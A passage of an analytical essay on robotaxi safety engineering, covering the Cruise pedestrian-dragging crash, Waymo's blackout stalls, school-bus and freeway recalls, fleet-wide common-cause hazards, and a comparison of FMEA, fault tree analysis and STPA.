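| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, dragging her underneath |
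| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning out of step with the others and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The car moved off again because of the way its software responded to collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It located the impact from the positions of the objects it had been tracking. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car, classified the crash as a side impact, and ordered the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map.

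Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The map error is a partial exception, since an engineer could reasonably call it a data fault. Otherwise the sensors, brakes and motor worked, and the software carried out the manoeuvre that its designers had chosen for a side impact. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

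The first impact is more disputed. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided any contact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the robotaxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the pedestrian was crossing its own lane, because the software predicted she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and to slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian. Koopman also warns readers to assume that the published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust.

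The people running the service also had the information they needed but did not use it in time. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and could see and hear what was happening. Twenty minutes later, Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but in their first meetings with federal and state regulators, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video and did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars.

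An analysis of component failures would have put the probability of this accident at zero. Road testing would probably have missed it too. After three weeks of checking old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that this flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles. At those rates, they had a 61% to 95% chance of covering that distance without such a collision.

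A comparison with human drivers might not have exposed the flaw either. On the roads where Waymo operates, human drivers would have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.7 million miles. Even if Cruise's flaw seriously injured someone every time it recurred, those injuries would occur at only about 5% to 47% of that rate, so a fleet with the flaw could still have a better overall record than human drivers.

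In all three cases, the software acted on false information about the situation, and its action would have been right if that information had been true. The lander's software had recorded that it was on the ground, MCAS had a reading that indicated a stall, and Cruise's software had recorded the pedestrian's position as beside the car. In her column, Leveson says that controllers, whether human or computer, most often take unsafe actions for this reason.

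### Functional insufficiencies

Carmakers have a standard for hazards like the one in the Cruise crash. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (inadequate designs or specifications). A situation that exposes an insufficiency, such as fog for a car that relies on cameras, is called a "triggering condition". The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

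The standard divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car would handle them safely:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have checked that the car copes | Engineers know that the car doesn't cope, so they change the design or restrict where it drives |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car would not cope, and nobody has found out yet |

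The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. Engineers look for unknown hazards through analysis and testing, then fix them or limit the car's use. The hazard of a pedestrian lying on the ground in front of a Cruise car was unknown until a crash on 2 October 2023. Cruise then changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

This improves on counting failures, but the unknown, hazardous group is dangerous and hard to measure because nobody has identified the conditions in it. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) notes that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the remaining unknown triggering conditions. Some conditions are combinations that few people would think to list. The Cruise dragging, for example, involved a collision in the next lane, a pedestrian low on the ground, a blocked lidar view and a wrong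 label on a map. Burton and McDermid also find the standard too narrow, because it concentrates on technical limits and leaves out management and regulation.

Their remedy is to build systems that can absorb unforeseen events. Cruise could have done this simply by keeping the car still after any collision until a remote operator had looked at the scene. The operators connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, so the wait would have been short. The rule would have worked even if nobody had imagined this particular crash. However, stationary robotaxis block traffic and fire engines, and Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise for earlier blockages influenced the decision to have cars pull over by themselves.

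### Should every harmful behaviour count as a failure?

Many engineers would find it odd to say that nothing failed when a spacecraft crashed into Mars. They could count every harmful behaviour as a failure of the whole system, which would make its reliability the same as its safety. The statistical methods for judging test miles already work this way, since they count a death whether or not a part broke. Burton and McDermid also call harmful interactions among a system's parts or with its surroundings "systemic failure".

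Leveson replies by distinguishing a system's goals from the constraints on how it may pursue them. She allows an exception where safety is the only goal, but thinks this almost never happens. Even air traffic control has to keep aircraft moving as well as keep them apart. Cruise's manoeuvre illustrates the danger of mixing goals and constraints, because clearing the lane served a goal while not dragging people was a constraint. If pulling over immediately prevented 1,000 blocked lanes for every person dragged, a reliability figure that counted both as failures would show 999 fewer failures.

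Counting violations of safety constraints separately would avoid this problem, so the objection seems right about definitions. But it does not justify the practice Leveson criticises, because nobody can calculate the rate of these violations from the failure rates of parts, and measuring it directly for rare harms takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

There is still disagreement about whether engineers should assign probabilities to such accidents before they happen. Leveson wants engineers to stop basing confidence on these estimates, which mostly cover random hardware failures and treat those failures as independent. Her criticism is fair for estimates of that kind, but the FAA's figure for the MAX included the crew's response and was a good reason to act faster than the agency did. Probabilities are most useful for ranking hazards already identified. They give little reassurance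 about unidentified hazards, and a regulator who sees only the final number can't tell how many of those there might be.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow, who developed his theory after the Three Mile Island accident, was more pessimistic than Leveson. Dulac and colleagues summarise the theory in terms of two properties. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these "normal", meaning inevitable, and concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

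Perrow argued that each safety device added to prevent such accidents makes the system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson gives a similar example from software. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control program, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself.

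Perrow focused mainly on small failures that combine in unexpected ways, whereas Leveson extends the idea to accidents in which nothing fails. She and her colleagues accept his description of the risk but reject his conclusion. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that it is one of the least effective. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly, or simplify the design. Air traffic controllers reduce coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting every possible cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

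This is a good reply to the claim that complex systems can't be made safer, but a less convincing one to the claim that some accidents will still happen. Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, and that designers choose complex, tightly coupled designs because such designs often do more and run more efficiently. So how much performance to give up for safety is partly a moral and political question.

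The makers of driverless cars face the same choice. They cannot simplify a city street, but they can loosen the coupling by having cars slow down when something strange happens nearby. The Cruise car needed 21.5 feet to stop at 18.4 miles an hour, and would have needed less than 12 feet at 10 miles an hour. But a fleet that slowed down for everything unusual in San Francisco would make trips longer and hold up the traffic behind it.

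## What hazards arise from fleets and their surroundings?

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a single cause can affect all of one company's robotaxis because they run the same software, rely on the same remote staff for guidance, and use the same mobile networks and depots. If a few hundred of them stop at once, they can block traffic across much of a city, including fire engines.

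A failure rate per vehicle does not show whether vehicles fail at the same time. Suppose that each of 1,000 robotaxis in a city gets stuck for one hour in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck at any given moment, and a tow truck can deal with it. If they all get stuck together, the city has no trouble for about six weeks and then has 1,000 stranded cars for an hour, even though each car's failure rate is the same as before.

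### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local customers of the utility PG&E. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of them were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

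Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so the car stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes the software also sends a request to remote assistance, a team of people who can view the car's camera feeds, to confirm that it is safe to cross. The team answers questions and gives advice, which the software can reject, but does not steer the car. After a request, the car waits at the junction until somebody replies, which usually happens quickly.

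This arrangement worked for several hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Some lights were out by noon, but Waymo noticed no particular difficulty until about 5 p.m. Then the requests rose far above their usual volume and the remote staff fell behind. Cars waited at junctions, some in the middle, and worsened existing traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and started parking cars or sending them back to depots. It resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

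The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo withheld this figure as confidential, then released it three weeks later. It counts stops, nearly two for each car in the area, though some accounts have treated it as the number of stranded robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic human drivers, so the figure overstates how often its cars got stuck at dark lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

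SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stranded Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

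### Explanations for the backlog

In the first few days, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff. Waymo says the connection worked but too many requests came in at the same time. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had caused no trouble in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had not stopped the service immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return had also been too optimistic.

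Koopman told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said that it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and proposed that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, was more critical of the planning, telling Axios that California "loses power all the time".

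Before Waymo gave its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company might lack a good way of sorting requests from its cars when they exceed its capacity. Poor sorting can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, answering the cars behind it first won't get them moving. Staff have to free the cars in a sensible order, which is hard if the company's systems treat every car as independent.

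Smith also objects to treating every stop as safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard, which a car would fail if it paused in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not have stopped.

These explanations are compatible, and Waymo now accepts much of the criticism. One of its managers told the hearing that the company "did not perform well" in communicating with the city. But Waymo maintained in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. That claim is hard to accept because an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

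Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark junctions without requesting human confirmation, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should prevent most of the surge in requests, but it removes a human check from each crossing. It presumably also requires a working connection to the cars. After an earthquake that damaged the mobile networks, a car might receive neither the message about the blackout nor an answer to its request.

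### A queue in which nothing fails

Relying on a shared staff can bring most of a fleet to a halt even when no car or person fails. In an invented example, 300 robotaxis are on the road during a blackout. Each one asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving, then waits for an answer. Ten remote assistants each take one minute per request, so together they can answer 10 requests a minute.

With all 300 cars moving, 30 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 20. Stopped cars send no new requests, however, so fewer arrive as the queue gets longer. It settles when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

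moving cars ÷ 10 minutes = 10 requests per minute

This gives 100 cars moving and 200 stopped. At any moment, 10 of the stopped cars are getting an answer and 190 are waiting for one. The average stop lasts 200 ÷ 10 = 20 minutes, although each answer takes only one minute. The jam forms quickly, with about 125 cars stopped after 10 minutes and 190 after half an hour.

If each car asked only once an hour, the same fleet would send about five requests a minute, and the staff would have half their time free. Between these two cases, the number of stopped cars rises steeply:

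| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 295 | 5 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 250 | 25 minutes |

Engineers who tested one car in the same blackout would not find the problem. The car would have the staff to itself, so it would wait only one minute after every 10 minutes of driving. It would be moving 91% of the time, compared with a third of the time as part of the fleet.

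Adding cars makes the jam worse. With 400 cars and the same 10 staff, 100 would still be moving and 300 would be stopped. If the company instead parked 200 of its original 300 cars off the street as soon as the blackout began, the remaining 100 would send about nine requests a minute. The staff could keep up, so roughly 90 cars would be moving, almost as many as before, and only about 10 would be stopped. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended its service sooner, though somebody would have had to recognise the surge within minutes.

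The example is too optimistic in some ways. It ignores the possibility that stopped cars block moving ones, which then send their own requests for help, and it assumes that every answer is correct.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on a normal day, but when Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, for its *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation, all seven refused to say. Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because messages take 0.25 seconds to reach them, compared with 0.15 seconds for staff in the United States. The longer delay might matter in a fast-moving situation, but it had little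 to do with the blackout, when cars waited for minutes because of the queue.

### Interference with first responders

A blocked ambulance does not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. If a patient dies because the ambulance came 40 minutes late, there is no collision to record, and the death will probably be attributed to the patient's illness. Even a complete record of collisions would therefore miss some of the harm that a fleet does to people outside its cars.

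Emergency services are also most likely to encounter stranded robotaxis when they are busiest. An earthquake or blackout leads to more emergency calls, knocks out traffic lights and increases requests for remote assistance, all at the same time. In San Francisco, Waymo said the surge in these requests was one reason it was slow to answer its hotline for first responders. City officials, who had to move some of the cars themselves, complained that firefighters and police were becoming a roadside assistance service.

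In a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or did not respond properly to flares, smoke, traffic cones and flashing lights. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that vehicles unable to deal safely with emergency crews endanger everyone.

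Morrison classified the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design is inadequate even if nothing has broken, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The classification fits a car that does not recognise a flare, but it fits the blackout less well, because most of the cars could cross a dark junction and there were too few people to answer their requests. Improving each car's perception would help with the first problem but only slightly with the second.

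The letter told developers to focus resources on the problem and to present their solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of the month. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the letter was not a binding rule. It named no company and set no performance standard. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced soon afterwards is more specific. It would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of receiving an official notice.

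### The same mistake in every car

Shared software creates a different kind of fleet hazard, because a fault introduced by one update reaches every car that receives it. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too soon.

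NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature that made a car move if it was in the way of a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes determined that the waiting car was obstructing the school bus, so the car drove past. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and better predictions were a reasonable goal, but the two together created the hazard.

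The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before it had formally decided on a recall. This speed is an advantage of shared software, since nobody can correct 3,000 human drivers in 12 days.

The correction does not seem to have been enough. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had behaved correctly until it received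 the answer. Its software did not reject the answer, although Waymo and its competitors say their software can reject dangerous advice.

Five other vehicles passed that bus, so human drivers don't set a high standard. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps in judging how much risk the cars add, but not in deciding what Waymo should do about a known fault in its fleet. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

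In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's errors in freeway construction zones show even more plainly that its cars' mistakes are not independent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five events in one day in Phoenix in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and one day in the San Francisco Bay Area when seven cars entered lanes under construction. If Bay Area cars made this mistake independently, at an average of one a week, the chance of seven or more on any given day would be about one in 5 billion. Presumably, cars with the same software misread similar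 cones in the same way.

According to the recall report, the software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips, updated the software and started again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, report what happened in the autumn:

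| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | Five incidents in Phoenix construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates all its driverless cars; freeway trips begin to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
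| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed for construction |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles based the ban on two recent incidents as well as the earlier ones. In the first, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The department dates this to 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), although the recall documents list three cars in a closure on 9 November. In the second, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (a traffic break), briefly using the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

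The department concluded that the driverless freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before the service can resume. Waymo then also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. At the end of November, it still had no final remedy for the closed lanes.

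On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another recall concerning junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

### How a fleet with few crashes can be an imminent hazard

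The department's finding can be right even though Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below that of human drivers. The finding concerns possible harm, which the crash rate counts only if it occurs. For example, a car driving at speed among construction workers is hazardous even if it hits no one.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence. Even with no collisions in 11 independent incidents, the chance of a collision per incident could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Three of these incidents involved cars in the same closure, so they were not all independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

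Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, and its latest figures end in June. Even if it included freeways, a serious crash in a construction zone would raise Waymo's injury-crash rate by only about half a percent, whether it injured one worker or six, because the record already contains roughly 180 injury crashes.

The department also had evidence that Waymo had changed its software in June and again in early November to correct the fault, and that its cars still entered closed lanes after both updates. A regulator can reasonably give these failed fixes more weight than a good average safety record, particularly when several cars might enter the next closed lane at once.

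The ban is narrow enough to keep most of the benefit, because Waymo's cars can still drive on city streets, where their good record comes from. But some passengers will make their freeway trips with human drivers instead, and people also drive into construction zones. Without a comparison of the two on freeways, nobody can yet say whether the ban will reduce total freeway injuries. It will mainly protect road workers and police officers, who did not choose to take part in the service and gain little from shorter robotaxi trips.

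## Can hazard analysis find what testing misses?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver before the San Francisco blackout showed that a surge of requests for help could strand them. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such problems by working out how a system could reach a hazardous state and what would prevent it. They can start before they have built anything. But the results depend heavily on the questions they ask, and engineers using the older methods mostly ask what could break.

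### Starting from a part or from an accident

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and trace the effects up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from the accident and work down through the combinations of events that could produce it, until they reach events they see no need to break down further. They then extract the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the accident. If a cut set contains only one event, the system has a single point of failure.

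The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared six methods of hazard analysis on control systems in nuclear plants. It presented the results to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), shows how much the starting point of an analysis matters. One plant's cooling-water system had a main controller and a standby. In the FMEA, the analysts noted that if the main controller failed, the standby would take over with no effect on the system, and stopped there. John Stetkar, one of the advisers, complained that nobody had asked whether the standby would work. The fault tree for the same system did cover both controllers failing together, for instance because of a fault in their shared software. Bruce Geddes, presenting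 for EPRI, said an FMEA of this system could run to thousands of pages without reaching those pairs of failures.

Stetkar blamed the analysts more than the method, since an FMEA can include a failed standby. Similarly, an analyst can put any event into a fault tree, even software that meets its specification but still does the wrong thing. But the analyst has to think of that event first, and neither method helps much with events in which nothing breaks.

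### Accidents as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson developed STAMP because she thought that chains of events explained too little. For example, in 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations of why typing "R" led to the turn. They include a rushed crew, a chart whose label for Rozo didn't match the computer's, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven fit the same chain of events, so knowing the chain isn't enough to decide what to fix.

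In STAMP, accidents happen because a system's controls do not enforce its safety constraints. The basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", which is a mental picture if the controller is a person and stored data if it is a computer. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had a wrong process model, because its software had recorded her as beside the car. Managers and the people who operate a machine also form a loop, as do regulators and the companies they oversee.

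These controls can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the company had shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. Leveson argues that by then almost any slip could have set off the accident, so calling one worker's mistake the root cause would be misleading.

### STPA in four steps

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, set out the method in four steps:

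1. Define the losses to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows each controller, its commands and its feedback.
3. Take each command and ask whether it could be hazardous if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Analysts usually check for commands in the wrong order as well.
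4. For each unsafe control action, work out scenarios that could lead to it.

Scenarios can include broken parts, but also late feedback, a wrong process model, or two controllers giving conflicting commands. Analysts then turn the results into constraints that the design must enforce.

### A worked example

Suppose a robotaxi company uses remote assistants, whose commands include confirming that a stopped car may proceed. The losses to avoid are injuries and delays to emergency crews. The hazards are that a car moves into someone else's path (a collision hazard) or blocks the road while stopped (a blocking hazard).

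The control structure has three levels. Operations managers decide how many cars are on the road and how many assistants are on duty. The assistants answer questions from the cars, and the software in each car drives it and may reject an answer. Feedback goes the other way. The software receives sensor data, and the assistants receive video and a question. The managers receive the length of the queue only if someone has arranged to send it to them.

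Going through the guide phrases produces at least five unsafe control actions:

| Guide phrase | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not confirm, although the way is clear and the car is blocking a junction | Blocking |
| Given | The assistant confirms while children are boarding a school bus ahead | Collision |
| Too late | The confirmation arrives after a pedestrian has stepped in front of the car | Collision |
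| Wrong order | The assistant releases the cars at the back of a line before the one at the front | Blocking |
| Lasts too long | The confirmation still applies when the car has stopped again for a new reason | Collision |

The school bus case resembles the one in Austin, where an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus had no active signals. Glare or another vehicle could hide the bus's lights in the video. The car's question might be worded for a quick yes or no, and the software might give the answer priority over its own sensors. A reasonable constraint is that a car stopped for a possible school bus must not pass it on one assistant's word. The car could wait until the bus leaves, which is safe but slow. The company could instead require a second assistant to agree, but both would see the same video and might make the same mistake.

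A late confirmation can do harm even when the assistant has read the video correctly. If the assistant takes five seconds to look and answer, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 7 metres, or about two lanes. The constraint is that a confirmation applies only to the scene the assistant saw, so it should expire after a few seconds, or as soon as the software detects anything new in the car's path. Expiry would also prevent confirmations from lasting too long.

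An assistant might fail to confirm because the connection has dropped, because the video is unclear, or because too many other cars are waiting. An analyst who had drawn one car and one assistant could easily miss the last cause. With the whole fleet in the diagram, the analyst has to ask what would make many cars send requests at once, and a blackout is an obvious answer. The resulting constraint covers the fleet: the company must not have more cars on the road than its staff could help if all of them met the same disturbance. If each car drives for T minutes between requests, an answer takes a minutes, and s assistants are on duty, then the number of cars N must satisfy

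N ≤ s × (T + a) / a

Ten assistants can serve at most 110 cars if each answer takes one minute and each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. The invented fleet of 300 cars in the previous section would need 28 assistants, and a few more in practice because requests come in bunches. The company could also meet the constraint by parking cars quickly or by making them ask less often. Either way, the managers need to see the queue growing, so the analysis also identifies missing feedback.

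This example makes STPA look good partly because the Austin incident and the blackout had already happened. Anyone who knows how an accident happened can draw a diagram that contains its cause, so a fair test has to use analysts who don't know.

### EPRI's blind tests

EPRI's comparison included such a test, based on an event at a nuclear plant. The plant had an emergency pump, driven by a steam turbine, that pushed water into the reactor. When operators started the pump in a routine test, it shut itself off, and it did so again on every later try.

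The 2013 NRC transcript explains why. A closed steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The control software was waiting for an "enable" signal, which a switch sent once the steam valve was 17% open. To protect the turbine from leaking valves, the software also cut off the steam if the speed reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before the signal arrived. The turbine could reach that speed in time only because it started from 700 rather than from a standstill. The control room displayed the water flow but not the turbine's speed, so the operators didn't know it was turning.

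The designers had expected leaks, and everything else worked as designed. Tests that started with the turbine at rest would have passed every time.

EPRI gave a diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, without telling them what had happened. About three days later they returned a list of possible problems that included a late enable signal, the root cause the plant had stated. Geddes said that neither a fault tree nor an FMEA of the design would have revealed it. To remedy this, the plant bypassed the switch so that the signal came immediately.

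This result is impressive, but it comes from one event and two analysts, and Thomas is one of the leading experts on STPA. The analysis was also incomplete, since EPRI worked through only one of the system's four control actions. The slides in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) list 14 specific causes under feedback for one unsafe version of that action, and three of them concern a late enable signal. That unsafe action was opening a valve further when the turbine was already spinning too fast, but in the real event the software closed the valve. So the analysts had found the weak point but not the exact sequence of events, and engineers would have had to investigate the other causes too.

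EPRI later combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). EPRI continued to give teams the original technical data on real events without telling them the outcome. In the transcript of a later meeting, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Joint Digital Instrumentation and Control Materials Structures* (2023), Matt Gibson of EPRI put the success rate close to 100%, but his account of the method did not give the number of trials. At 95% confidence, five successes in five trials would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and twenty in twenty with a rate as low as 86%.

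A success rate also leaves out false alarms. Each event in these tests involved a known problem, so a team that listed every conceivable problem would always succeed. EPRI could measure false alarms by including some sound designs and counting how many warnings the teams raised about them.

Gibson attributed the result more to using a systematic method than to using a perfect one. He said another organisation had put its best people in a room for three weeks and still missed problems because they were only brainstorming.

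### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the three methods more evenly. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, the students had two hours of training, then two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

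| Method | Average share of requirements | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups wrote the most requirements and took the longest. They wrote 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23% more time, so they wrote slightly more per minute, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner count the longer time as lower efficiency. The STPA groups might have written even more without the two-hour limit, which they nearly reached.

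The paper calls the first measure "recall", but the researchers had no list of correct requirements to check the groups' answers against. The three averages add up to 100%, which suggests that each is a method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote down. A group could therefore raise its score by splitting one requirement into two, and the measure doesn't show whether the requirements were correct or important. The researchers also sorted requirements into types partly with a scheme from Leveson's book, which may have favoured her method. With only nine group reports, three for each method, the experiment is better evidence that beginners can use STPA productively than that professionals would find more real hazards with it.

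### Evidence from regulators and vehicles

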